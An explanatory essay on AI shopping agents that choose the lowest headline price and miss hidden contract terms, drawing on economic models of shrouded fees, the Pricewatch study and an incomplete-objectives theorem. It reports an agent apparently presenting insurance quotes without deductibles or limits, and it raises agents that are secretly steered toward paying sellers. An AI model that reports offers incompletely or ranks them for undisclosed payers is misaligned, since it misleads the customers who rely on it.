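# Hidden contract terms and AI agents that shop for the lowest headline price

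## What shopping agents do and which terms a headline price leaves out

A comparison-shopping agent is an AI system that searches offers for a customer and recommends one or buys it. Price comparison websites have done part of this job for years. *Is your region the best at switching energy supplier* (2017), from the consumer organisation Which?, describes auto-switching services that could move a British household to whichever energy deal the service calculated to be best, and keep checking after that. Newer agents can search, read and fill in forms for a wide range of products, on an instruction as short as "find me the cheapest". Sometimes an offer has the lowest advertised price because other terms in the contract contain the rest of the cost, and an agent that ranks by advertised price will pick it anyway.

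Suppose a customer asks an agent for the cheapest home broadband, and the agent finds two offers (the figures are invented). Offer A costs £22 a month for six months and £38 a month after that. It adds a £35 set-up fee at the checkout, the contract runs for 18 months, and leaving early costs £60. Offer B costs £29 a month, with no other fees, and the customer can leave at any time.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
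|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | £22 a month | £29 a month |
| Months 1 to 6 | £132 | £174 |
| Months 7 to 12 | £228 | £174 |
| Set-up fee | £35 | none |
| Cost over the year | £395 | £348 |
| Cost if the customer leaves after a year | £455 | £348 |

An agent that sorts by advertised price picks A. The customer then pays £47 more over the year, or £107 more if they move house and have to end the contract early. After six months A is still £7 cheaper, even with the set-up fee, so an agent that compares only six months of costs will choose wrongly for a customer who stays the full year.

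The £22 is the headline price, the single figure that a seller advertises or a comparison ranks by. The total cost is everything the customer can expect to pay over the period considered, including fees and later price rises. A hidden term is any condition that affects cost or value but is absent from the headline price. Even a condition printed in large type beside the price counts as hidden if it doesn't affect the ranking.

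### The kinds of hidden term

Some hidden terms are fees that every buyer pays but sees only late in the purchase. For example, a concert ticket advertised at £40 costs £47 on the last screen, where a £7 booking fee is added. The set-up fee in offer A is the same kind of fee.

A contingent charge is due only if something happens, such as a late payment or a month of low usage. A common example is the return fee, which many retailers now charge, according to Downes's guide for Which?, *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*. A customer who orders shoes in three sizes to try on will pay the fee nearly every time, while one who keeps everything never will. An agent therefore can't estimate the cost of a contingent charge without some idea of how its customer is likely to behave.

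An introductory rate, or teaser rate, is a low price for a limited first period, such as £3 a month for the first three months of a streaming service that then charges £11 a month. The contract fixes the rise in advance, but nobody knows on the day of purchase whether the customer will still be subscribed when it takes effect.

An exit fee is a charge for ending a contract before its term is over. Fixed-price energy plans often carry one, and it can cancel out the savings from switching. A household that pays £50 to leave its old tariff loses money if the new one saves it only £40. A fairly simple program can allow for this if somebody builds in the rule. Switchcraft's *We've helped people save millions on their bills*, an undated description of a British auto-switching service, promises that the service will move customers on fixed plans only in the last 49 days of the plan, when they owe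 no exit fee. Exit fees are one form of lock-in, which covers any term or obstacle that makes leaving difficult or expensive. A gym that accepts cancellations only in person on weekday mornings also locks its members in, even if it charges no exit fee.

Thin cover is mainly a problem with insurance. In another invented example, one car policy costs $900 a year with a $500 deductible (the part of each claim that the customer pays), and a second costs $780 with a $2,000 deductible. In a year without a claim, the second policy saves $120. In a year with one $3,000 repair, its holder pays $2,780 in total, compared with $1,400 under the first policy. Low limits on what the insurer will pay have a similar effect, but they can leave the customer with far larger losses.

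Poor service is harder to quantify because it isn't written in the contract. A broadband company may keep its price down by employing too few people to answer the phone, which customers discover when their connection fails.

Sellers who compete on the headline price have a reason to recover money through terms like these, so an agent that shops on price alone will probably encounter them more often than if it chose at random.

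### What agents do at the end of 2026

Chatbots answer questions and retrieve information, while agents also act for the user, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. This matters for hidden terms because a tool that only recommends a product leaves the user at least one chance to read the contract, and an agent that also makes the purchase may remove that chance.

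Many of the tools for household contracts still only provide advice. MoneySuperMarket, a British comparison site, has an app inside ChatGPT that compares insurance, loans, broadband packages and current accounts. FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds energy comparison to ChatGPT app* (2026) reports that the app now covers energy tariffs too. The customer still decides whether to switch. Insurify, an American insurance marketplace, started a similar ChatGPT app in February 2026. Customers who want to buy finalise the cover on Insurify's own site, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026).

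The best-known agent that buys is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and Meta says it can also sell a car or lower a bill (Revell, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). Two weeks later it topped Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, 2026). In November OpenAI followed with Wallet, which lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026).

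Spending limits of that kind give only limited protection against hidden terms. If the limit is only a sum of money, say £100, offer A passes because the first month and the set-up fee come to £57, although the contract commits the customer to £623 over 18 months.

Very few people let agents buy for them so far, but the number is rising quickly. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, while AI-generated traffic to American retail sites rose 91% from the year before. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, puts orders placed by agents at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The two figures are compatible because Forter counts only orders on its own network of merchants, and a multiple that large mostly reflects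 how few such orders there were in 2025. In the week to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of the agents' orders on that network, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

Forter's data also show a change in how agents reach the checkout. Some use a commerce protocol, a channel through which the shop gives the agent direct access to its checkout, while others use the shop's ordinary web pages as a person would. The share of agents' orders placed through the shop's own pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November, when Muse was in use. An agent on these pages should at least encounter the same fees added late in the checkout that a person would see, but it may not take them into account. An agent can also use these pages only if the shop lets it in. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026),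 so some offers may never enter the comparison.

Agents that switch or cancel an existing contract unprompted are harder to find. They need a broad mandate, meaning the customer has authorised them to do a wide range of things without asking again. The auto-switching services come closest, and they predate the current agents. Switchcraft emails the customer about the chosen supplier and goes ahead unless the customer objects. The customer can still cancel for up to five working days after Switchcraft starts the switch. Fully autonomous AI buying is not readily available in Britain, which Downes attributes largely to payment rules that require "active consent" at the point of sale. For energy, broadband and bank accounts, the AI tools that have drawn public notice seem to be advisers like MoneySuperMarket's. An agent that can fill in forms could presumably complete a supplier's switching form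 if its user asked, and lowering a bill might sometimes require this, but there is little evidence yet of how often it happens or how well it works.

On 23 September, Insurify blocked Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, from its insurance comparison platform. Insurify complained that Muse showed only the price of each policy and left out limits, deductibles, discounts, eligibility and disclosures. "An insurance quote is an offer of coverage, not just a price," a spokesperson said in Hemenway's *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (2026). Insurify sells policies itself and has an interest in where customers compare them, so its account of a rival channel may be biased. Still, its complaint closely matches the problem of thin cover, because an agent that compares only premiums will pick a policy with a $2,000 deductible over one with a lower deductible and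 a slightly higher premium.

Other companies in the industry have opened to agents instead of blocking them. In October the home insurer Kin opened its quoting to ChatGPT (Recamara, 2026, *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents*). By 3 December two marketplaces, Insurify and The Zebra, had also opened to personal agents, which can now compare quotes and shop for cover there. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) adds that Buddy, an insurance technology company, supports quoting, payment and binding (putting the cover into force) through agents in early access. The insurer Lemonade is still preparing its support. Buddy's arrangement deserves the closest attention because when an agent can bind a policy, the customer may not read about the deductible until after an accident.

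### Unseen, uncounted and misvalued terms

The bad recommendation that led the customer to offer A could have had quite different causes that look the same from the outside.

An unseen term is one the agent never encountered. The set-up fee is unseen when an agent compares offers from a list of advertised prices, because the fee appears only at the checkout.

Or the agent may have read that the price rises to £38, and even mentioned it in its summary, but still ranked the offer by its £22 headline price. The price rise is then an uncounted term. A person can make the same mistake by reading the small print and then choosing by the headline price.

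An agent misvalues a term when it sees and counts the term but misjudges what the customer would accept. Say a different deal, with an 18-month contract, really is £30 cheaper over the year. The agent calculates the saving correctly and concludes that it is enough to compensate for the commitment. But the customer expects to move abroad in the spring and would have paid far more than £30 to avoid being tied in. Reading more of the contract would not have helped, because the agent was missing a fact about the customer.

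A Visa test gives some idea of how common such misjudgements are. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips led to a purchase that matched the shopper's needs or to a suitable suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games. These were one-off purchases without long contracts, so the 57% can't be applied to broadband or insurance. But agents that fail to ask about games also seem unlikely to ask whether the shopper plans to move house.

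The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. An unseen term calls for better access to the contract, an uncounted one for a proper calculation, and a misvalued one for a question to the customer. A tester can often tell them apart by supplying the information that might be missing. If the agent switches to B when given the full terms, it had not seen them. If it switches only when also given the yearly totals, that suggests it had the terms but left them out of the calculation. If it still chooses A, the fault is probably in its estimate of what the customer wants. Real cases are harder to diagnose. Muse's stripped-down insurance quotes could mean that it never read the deductibles or that it read them and left them out, and Insurify's complaint is consistent with both.

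An agent may read every clause, do the arithmetic correctly and understand the customer, but still recommend A because its operator is paid to do so. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher warn that dominant retail platforms may build agents that favour the platform's own interests, and that customers may find a biased algorithm much harder to detect than a biased salesperson. One bad contract won't show whether an agent was careless or steered by payment, but a pattern across many customers might. An honest but careless agent should err towards the sellers that leave most out of the headline price, and a steered agent towards the sellers that pay. Better arithmetic won't reduce steering, but disclosure may, and British guidance already expects a business that runs a comparison agent to reveal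 how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. This is narrower than a promise that no seller can pay for a place in Muse's recommendations.

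## Why the lowest headline price tends to carry worse terms

An agent that shops by headline price will tend to pick offers with worse-than-average terms, even if it takes no money from sellers. One cause is the instruction, which leaves out most of what the customer cares about. Another is statistical, since the offer with the lowest headline price is often the one that leaves out the most cost. Sellers make both problems worse when they design their offers around the one number that customers compare.

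### What an incomplete instruction gives up

The request "Find me the cheapest broadband" leaves out other things the customer wants, such as a price that holds after month six and the freedom to leave. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about" as a common mistake in AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such incomplete objectives to commercial contracts, which also fail to cover everything the parties intended.

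Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving attributes out of an objective does damage. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot maximizes it. Each attribute has a minimum value.

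If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective does mention, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

That isn't always seriously harmful, since life at the floor may be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, for any level of well-being, the set of possible states of the world that are at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that a move far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or below that level. Diminishing returns to every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a floor that is low enough for the chosen level. When both conditions hold,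 fully optimising any incomplete objective leaves the person below that level.

The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best possible outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement, and nothing can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, pursuing any two of the four attributes raises the designer's overall utility at first and lowers it later.

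A seller's revenue limits the terms it can offer. A broadband company that has to cover its costs can afford a low first-year price, a low later price, free exit or good service, but probably not all of them together. If an agent haggles only over the monthly price, the company can lower it in return for a longer contract, then again for a higher exit fee, and continue until each of those terms is as bad for the customer as the law or the company's reputation allows. A legal cap on exit fees would limit the customer's loss.

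The theorem fits that negotiating agent better than it fits most shopping agents, which choose from a fixed list of offers. A list of only ten offers may not include one with every omitted term at its worst. But the model describes fairly well what could happen to a market over time if many agents chose the lowest headline price and sellers kept adjusting their terms to win.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to require the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the stated objective is a real gain. A customer could come close to this by asking for a cheaper tariff that doesn't lengthen the commitment or raise the exit fee. But the customer has to think of those terms first, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. The second is for the person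 to revise the objective as circumstances change. This works if the objective always covers what matters most at that moment, the robot moves slowly enough for the person to keep up, and it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without some gain in return. An agent that asks "The cheapest deal ties you in for two years, is that all right?" before buying gives its customer a chance to revise the objective.

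Economists had already met the problem in the design of pay. In the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Staff at a call centre, for example, can answer more calls or solve more problems, and the employer may be able to count only the calls. In that extreme case, the best bonus per call is proportional to

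value of extra effort on calls − (value of extra effort on problems × effort on problems displaced by each unit of effort on calls).

If an extra hour spent answering calls or solving problems is worth £10 to the employer, and each extra hour on calls takes an hour away from solving problems, the employer gains nothing from the switch. It should therefore pay a flat wage, even though it can measure calls well and staff would respond strongly to a bonus. An AI agent has no wage, but its developer chooses what to reward in training. If the developer can measure only headline savings, rewarding them more strongly will make the agent neglect other terms more.

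### Why the winner of a price ranking is a biased pick

An agent that picks from a fixed list can do badly even if no seller reacts to it. Let p be an offer's headline price and h its hidden cost, which is everything the customer will pay on top of the headline price. The total cost is then p + h. Both p and h are measured from their market averages, so p = −£5 means the headline price is £5 below average. Let s be the standard deviation of p (roughly, its typical distance from the average), t the standard deviation of h, and r the correlation between p and h. If r is negative, offers with low headline prices tend to have high hidden costs.

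If p and h follow a joint normal distribution, the average hidden cost of offers with a given headline price is

expected h = r × (t / s) × p.

The lowest of several headline prices lies, on average, k standard deviations below the mean, where k depends only on the number of offers. It is about 0.56 for two offers, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The winner's expected headline price is therefore −k × s, and putting this into the formula gives an expected hidden cost of −r × k × t, which is above average whenever r is negative. The expected saving on total cost, compared with picking an offer at random, is

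true saving = k × (s + r × t).

If ten offers have a standard deviation of £10 in headline price and £12 in hidden cost, with a correlation of −0.8 between the two, the offer with the lowest headline price would have a headline price about £15.40 below average and a hidden cost about £14.80 above average. The customer would save only about 60p overall compared with the average offer.

An agent that ranked the same offers by p + h would do much better. The standard deviation of the total is √(s² + t² + 2rst), or about £7.20 here, and the best of ten offers is 1.54 standard deviations below average, a saving of about £11.10. The headline price gives almost no help in finding such offers, because its correlation with total cost is only about 0.06.

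Choosing by headline price leaves the customer worse off than picking at random once |r| × t exceeds s. In the example, |r| × t is £9.60 and s is £10, just below that threshold. If t, the standard deviation of hidden cost, rises to £15, the customer is about £3.10 worse off.

| Ten offers, headline price varying by £10 | Saving if ranked by headline price | Saving if ranked by total cost |
|---|---|---|
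| Same hidden cost on every offer | £15.40 | £15.40 |
| Hidden cost varies by £12, r = 0 | £15.40 | £24.00 |
| Hidden cost varies by £12, r = −0.4 | £8.00 | £18.70 |
| Hidden cost varies by £12, r = −0.8 | £0.60 | £11.10 |
| Hidden cost varies by £15, r = −0.8 | −£3.10 | £14.20 |

In the last of these markets, a wider search makes the result worse. With a hundred offers instead of ten, the agent that ranks by headline price ends up about £5 worse off than if it had picked at random, because it finds an even lower headline price that comes with an even higher hidden cost. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that several researchers have proposed limiting how hard an AI system optimises when its objective may be wrong. That would reduce the loss here, but counting the hidden cost h in the ranking would turn it into a saving.

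An agent that tries to estimate h has a milder version of the problem. Its estimates will contain errors, so the offer that looks cheapest in total will tend to be one whose hidden cost it has underestimated.

One reason to expect a negative r is that sellers cover their costs from p and h combined. If all sellers had the same costs and profit, and collected every pound of h themselves, p + h would be identical for every offer. Each pound off the headline price would add a pound to h, so r would be −1 and the true saving would be zero. Differences in efficiency push r upwards, since a well-run company can afford to keep both p and h low.

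A lower headline price leaves customers worse off only if, on average, they lose more than a pound's worth through worse terms for each pound they save. This can happen when a bad term hurts the customer more than it benefits the seller. For instance, a company might save £2 per customer by making cancellation difficult, while each customer loses an afternoon.

### Why honest rivals don't expose hidden charges

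Even in a competitive market, an honest seller often fails to win customers by pointing out its rivals' hidden charges. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. They define a shrouded attribute as a feature that a seller hides although it could reveal it at almost no cost.

Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but each ends up spending $20 on things like parking and phone calls, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the room price down until the hotel just breaks even, so Hilton advertises it at $80.

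A rival chain called Transparent now offers rooms at $100 with free extras and advertises that Hilton's extras are expensive. Guests who learn this can avoid Hilton's extras, perhaps by using their own phones and coming by taxi, at an inconvenience worth $10. Hilton's $80 room then costs them the equivalent of $90, which is still less than Transparent's $100, so they stay with Hilton. Transparent gains no customers from its campaign, and Hilton loses $20 on every guest who listens, so neither chain has a reason to educate guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

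In the general model only some customers are unaware of the add-on. Let m be their share, F the most that a seller can charge for the add-on, and e the cost to an informed customer of avoiding it. When m is greater than e / F, there is an equilibrium in which every seller hides the add-on and charges F for it. The base price is then

cost + normal profit − m × F,

so the money from unaware customers goes into lowering the price that everyone sees. With the hotel's figures, e / F is a half. Suppose that 60% of guests are unaware and that competition leaves no profit. The room costs $88, unaware guests pay $108 in all, and informed guests pay $98 including their trouble. The honest hotel at $100 attracts neither group, since the unaware guests see only $88 and the informed ones already have a better deal.

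If only 40% of guests are unaware, the subsidy shrinks and the room costs $92. Informed guests would then face a total of $102, counting the inconvenience of avoiding the extras, so the honest hotel can attract them. The model then has an equilibrium with open prices, in which the room costs $90, the extras cost $10 and everyone buys both. Hidden charges are therefore easiest to sustain when many customers overlook them and informed customers can avoid them with little inconvenience.

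An agent that ranks hotels by room price behaves like an unaware guest, and widespread use of such agents would raise m. An agent that reads the terms and helps its customer avoid the extras gets the $98 deal at the other guests' expense. The hotel with the lowest headline price is then the best choice for that customer, though it can be a bad deal for one who ends up paying for the extras.

The share of customers who are unaware varies by market. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. In a British survey, half of respondents had no information about their own bank's charges for common services. These figures suggest that m can be large, but they don't prove that sellers caused the ignorance, because some costs are hard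 to find out anyway. Customers also learn from experience, so Gabaix and Laibson expect each hidden fee to fade over time and sellers to replace it with new ones.

### When sellers profit from add-ons

In that model, competition lowers base prices enough to offset all the add-on revenue, so sellers earn the same profit as they would without hidden charges. *A Model of Add-on Pricing* (Ellison, 2005) describes conditions in which sellers keep some of that revenue as profit.

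Two shops sell a basic product and an upgraded version that costs them no more to make. They advertise only the basic price, so customers must make the small effort of visiting a shop to learn the price of the upgrade. Once there, nobody will leave because the price is slightly higher than they expected, so each shop always has a reason to charge a little more. The price of the upgrade therefore rises to the most its buyers are willing to pay.

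If customers are all fairly similar, they all buy the upgrade, and its price works like a fixed charge on every bill. Competition then lowers the advertised price by the same amount, so neither profits nor customers' total costs change.

But suppose that half the customers are what Ellison calls "cheapskates", who switch shops over small price differences and won't pay much for the upgrade. For illustration, say ordinary customers would pay up to £10 extra to use their preferred shop and value the upgrade at £9, while cheapskates would pay up to £2.50 extra and value it at £2.25. The shops then earn £2.20 on each basic sale and £11.20 on each upgraded one, an average of £6.70 per customer. If they sold only the complete product, they would earn £4 per customer.

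The shops don't compete this extra profit away because a lower advertised price attracts mainly cheapskates, who bring in £2.20 each instead of the average £6.70. Both groups of customers are worse off. Ordinary customers pay £7.20 more for the same product, and cheapskates save £1.80 but go without an upgrade they value at £2.25. The result depends on the assumption that people who buy add-ons care less about small price differences. If both groups were equally ready to switch, competition would return all the add-on profits to customers.

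Ellison points out a gap in this explanation. If shops could advertise both prices for free, each would gain by advertising a slightly cheaper upgrade, and the arrangement would collapse. Something else must therefore keep shops from advertising the upgrade price. Advertising it may cost too much, or the market may include unaware customers like those in Gabaix and Laibson's model. A third possibility, which bears directly on shopping agents, is that customers can't search by the full price. Travel websites let people search for the base price of a rental car but not for the price with insurance and fuel, so a company that cuts its insurance price gives up revenue without attracting anyone who searches that way. Ellison notes that the market could equally well settle into a state where sellers post all their prices and customers examine them all. Agents that request only the headline price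 help to keep a market in the worse state, where the other prices stay hidden.

Competition may also fail because the headline price can fall only so far. A bank that can't charge less than nothing for a current account, for example, can't return all of its overdraft income to customers through that price. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016) find that, in markets with such a floor, sellers can profit from hidden charges more reliably on bad products than on good ones. If a product is worth having and there are enough sellers, one of them will eventually reveal the charges, and the profit from deception disappears. If the product is a waste of money, revealing the charges only drives customers away, so every seller keeps them hidden.

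### The evidence from Pricewatch

Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied what sellers do when customers can compare one price very easily. They used data from Pricewatch, a search engine that listed offers for computer parts from cheapest to most expensive. Its customers were mostly knowledgeable, and the shops were small firms that advertised little and relied on the list for business. Ellison and Ellison recorded the lowest 12 or 24 prices for four types of memory module every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. They matched these prices to daily sales and wholesale costs from one retailer, whose two websites each sold a low-, medium- and high-quality version of every type.

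Demand for the low-quality modules was very sensitive to price. The estimated elasticities ranged from −17.4 to −33.1 across the four types, so a 1% price rise would cut a site's sales by very roughly 17% to 33%. Most of this effect came from the site's position on the list. For the type with the most data, falling from first place to seventh reduced sales of low-quality modules by 83%.

It also reduced the site's sales of medium-quality modules by 66% and of high-quality ones by 51%, although the list ranked only the cheapest version. This low-quality module was a loss leader, a product that a shop sells for little or no profit to attract customers to something else. Its margin was between −2.5% and 4.3% of the sale price, compared with roughly 16% to 20% for medium quality and 24% to 27% for high quality. The retailer's margin across all its memory modules was about 12%, whereas price sensitivity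 alone would have suggested only 3% to 6%.

The retailer's sales also fit the explanation about cheapskates. When one of its sites was first on a list for the larger modules, 63% of the units it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when a site was tenth. A lower advertised price brought in more customers, but a larger share of them bought only the low-quality version.

The terms of sale were often a bigger problem than the quality of the memory modules. In its early days Pricewatch ranked offers by item price alone, and it became fairly common for shops to list a module at $1 and add $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch responded by capping standard ground shipping for memory at $11 and showing shipping charges in a separate column. Many shops then charged exactly $11, and one warned that orders with standard shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Some offers came with no warranty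 and a 20% restocking fee on returns. On a $70 module that fee would be $14, which is more than the customer would have saved by choosing the low price.

Sellers also made the product worse to rank higher on the list. According to the study, a better module sometimes cost a retailer only $1 or $2 more at wholesale. The cheapest processors came without a cooling fan. An experienced person can attach one in under a minute, but a novice may fit it so badly that it ruins a $200 chip, so the hidden cost to some customers could be far larger than the seller's saving. A shop that offered a decent product on fair terms would have been listed below dozens of cheaper offers.

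In 2001, Yahoo's shopping search collected prices automatically, much like an agent that reads them from web pages. For one type of memory module, its five cheapest results came from shops that had got the software to read their price as zero. A person who clicked through could easily see the real price, which was 50% to 100% higher than on Pricewatch.

The study supports the account of seller design well, but its sales data come from a single retailer in an extreme market, where one list brought in most of the customers. The loss-leader effect is also less certain than the main estimates suggest. It holds up when the authors use wholesale costs to correct for the possibility that prices were responding to demand, but it disappears when they instead use prices for modules of a different speed. They consider both corrections too imprecise to settle the matter. In a separate test that does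 support the effect, customers who bought better modules from one of the retailer's two sites tended to choose the site that ranked higher on the low-quality list, although both sold identical products.

Ellison and Ellison also didn't estimate r, the correlation between headline price and hidden cost across offers, so we can't take a value for the selection formula from Pricewatch. A $1 module with $40 shipping suggests that r was strongly negative before the cap. Pricewatch eventually required shops to report their shipping charges and ranked offers by the price including shipping. Ellison and Ellison thought this was working, except that customers who wanted faster delivery still had to compare the charges for it by hand.

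### When the lowest headline price is a good guide

This argument doesn't apply when terms are standard. If every offer has the same hidden cost, ranking by headline price and ranking by total cost give the same order. Two shops that sell the same sealed product with the same delivery charge and return rights come close to this.

Term life insurance may be another, since it pays an agreed sum if the holder dies within a fixed period, and policies differ less than car or home policies do. Comparison websites for life insurance appeared in the United States in 1996. An earlier version of Ellison and Ellison's study (2004) cites research which found that term life premiums fell by 12% that year and 8% the next, mostly for the kinds of people likely to use the internet. Other things may also have lowered premiums, but the pattern is consistent with simple price comparison working.

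Hidden costs can also be unrelated to the headline price. The winner's hidden cost is then average, and the customer keeps the whole £15.40 saving in the example, although an agent that counted h could have saved £24. With a positive r, low headline prices go with low hidden costs, and the true saving is larger than it looks. This might happen where efficient companies compete with badly run ones, or where a cheap seller has built its reputation on having no extra fees.

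Before relying on headline prices, an agent can read the full terms of a sample of offers, work out h for its own customer and check whether the offers with the lowest headline prices have the highest hidden costs. The result depends on the customer. In Texas, for example, an electricity plan's advertised rate may apply only near a particular level of usage. A sample of ten or twenty offers gives only a rough estimate of r, so an agent that has already read that many contracts might as well rank them by total cost. The relationship between headline prices and hidden costs may also change as sellers adapt to AI buyers, and researchers have begun to study this in simulated markets.

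## Obtaining the full terms before comparing offers

To rank offers by total cost, an agent needs to know the same set of terms for every offer. Sellers rarely put them all on one page, so the agent has to work from a list of terms and keep looking until it has found each one or knows why it can't.

### What the agent has to find

The list below covers most household contracts.

| Field | What to record | Where to look |
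|---|---|---|
| Mandatory charges | Every fee the customer can't avoid, including tax and delivery | Checkout |
| Contingent charges | The amount and what triggers it, such as £12 for a late payment | Standard label or price list |
| Term | The minimum length and the start date | Listing |
| Price after the introductory period | The new price, or the formula for it, and the date it starts | Small print on the listing, then the full contract |
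| Renewal | Whether the contract renews itself, for how long and at what price | Full contract |
| Notice | How far ahead the customer must tell the seller they are leaving | Full contract |
| Exit fee | The amount or formula, and the date after which it no longer applies | Standard label or full contract |
| Cancellation route | Online, by phone, by letter or in person | Full contract and help pages |
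| Exclusions | What the seller won't supply or pay for | Full contract or policy document |

A listing is the page or search result where the customer first sees the offer. It is the easiest source to read and usually the least complete. The checkout shows what the customer pays today, but often not what they will pay next year. A standard label summarizes the terms in a format set by a regulator, so an agent can find the same item in the same place for every seller, but only some products have one. The full contract has the most detail, and it may refer to a separate price list that the agent must also open.

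Dates matter as much as amounts. If a contract renews on 1 March and requires 30 days' notice, the customer has to cancel by the end of January.

Putting a concert ticket or a hotel room in a basket can reserve it, temporarily preventing others from buying it. An agent needs its customer's permission before doing this, and it shouldn't proceed to payment until it has compared the totals.

### Why a missing term isn't zero

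An exit-fee field may be empty because the agent read the whole contract and found no exit fee. The fee is then probably zero, since a seller can't normally charge a fee that isn't in the contract. The field may also be empty because the agent read only the listing, in which case the fee is unknown. A program that stores both cases as a blank will probably treat both as zero when it adds up the costs, which favors the sellers that disclose least.

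Suppose an agent compares three broadband offers over a year. It can't find the set-up fee for two of them, and the other companies it has checked charge between nothing and £50. (The figures are invented.)

| | Known cost over the year | Set-up fee | Total if a missing fee counts as zero | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer C | £288 | not found | £288 | £288 to £338 |
| Offer D | £312 | none | £312 | £312 |
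| Offer E | £345 | not found | £345 | £345 to £395 |

If missing fees count as zero, C is the cheapest by £24. With the range of possible fees filled in, C is cheaper than D only if C's set-up fee is below £24, so the agent can't yet tell which is cheaper. E can't be cheaper than D whatever its fee, so the agent only needs to find C's fee. If it can't find that, D is the cautious choice, because C could cost £26 more.

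The agent could instead assume that C charges the average set-up fee of the other companies. That is better than assuming zero but probably still too low, because a company with no set-up fee has good reason to advertise that.

Some terms put no upper limit on the cost. For example, if a clause lets the seller raise the price at any time by any amount, the agent can't estimate the cost from that clause alone. It may be able to find a limit in another field. If the customer can leave free of charge on 30 days' notice, they will pay the higher price for about a month at most, provided they spot the increase and cancel promptly.

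### How often web pages settle the total price

Missing totals are very common. In October 2026, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Get In, Decide, Prove* whether shops' websites give an agent enough information to make a purchase. Unlike most earlier benchmarks, which gave different agents the same shops, theirs kept the task the same and varied the shops.

The largest part of the study covered 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers selling in the United States and Canada. For each one, a program opened one product page and the shop's policy pages and checked them against a simple order: one item, delivered to a New York address within ten days, returnable for 14 days, for no more than the displayed price plus 25%. A shop passed the test on total price if its pages gave a total or a firm upper limit. Only 18 of the 330 passed. At another 178 shops, the program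 could read the pages, but they didn't establish the total, because of tax in 137 cases and shipping in the other 41. The remaining 134 were undecided, mostly because the program couldn't find, read or interpret the relevant page.

A good agent could do better than 18 out of 330. The program didn't use published tax rates, so a page that said only "plus tax" failed. New York City's sales tax is just under 9%, or about $7 on an $80 item. With a $100 budget, an agent that looked up the rate could calculate that $13 was left for shipping, which may be all it needs. The rules were also strict in places. When an AI model reviewed 192 of the program's verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with only 57% of the failures, often because the page did contain the missing term. The authors' company has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, and a partner that runs a shopping agent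 supplied most of the sample. Even so, tax and shipping are such common charges that an agent should expect to find them missing.

The study also examined four large companies in detail, with seven conditions for each purchase. All four left either the total or the refund terms unsettled, in ways that show where an agent's fields are likely to go wrong:

- An airline had one page promising cancellation without penalty within 24 hours and another saying that part of the fare wasn't refundable.
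- A hotel disclosed a compulsory nightly fee for the website's default dates, but not for the dates the customer wanted. It left the cancellation terms to the booking confirmation.
- A subscription service gave the price of its hardware, shipping and tax only inside an order process that its site told automated visitors not to enter.
- A resort included a compulsory charge in its nightly rate but gave no information about tax.

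The resort's cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the customer's requirements, so an agent could reject the offer without working out the total. It makes sense to check the customer's firm requirements first, then look for missing prices only for the offers that meet them.

The scores in the study come with ranges like those in the broadband example. If L is the share of the tests that a site passed and C is the share that the researchers could decide, the site's score out of 100 lies between

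100 × L and 100 × (L + 1 − C).

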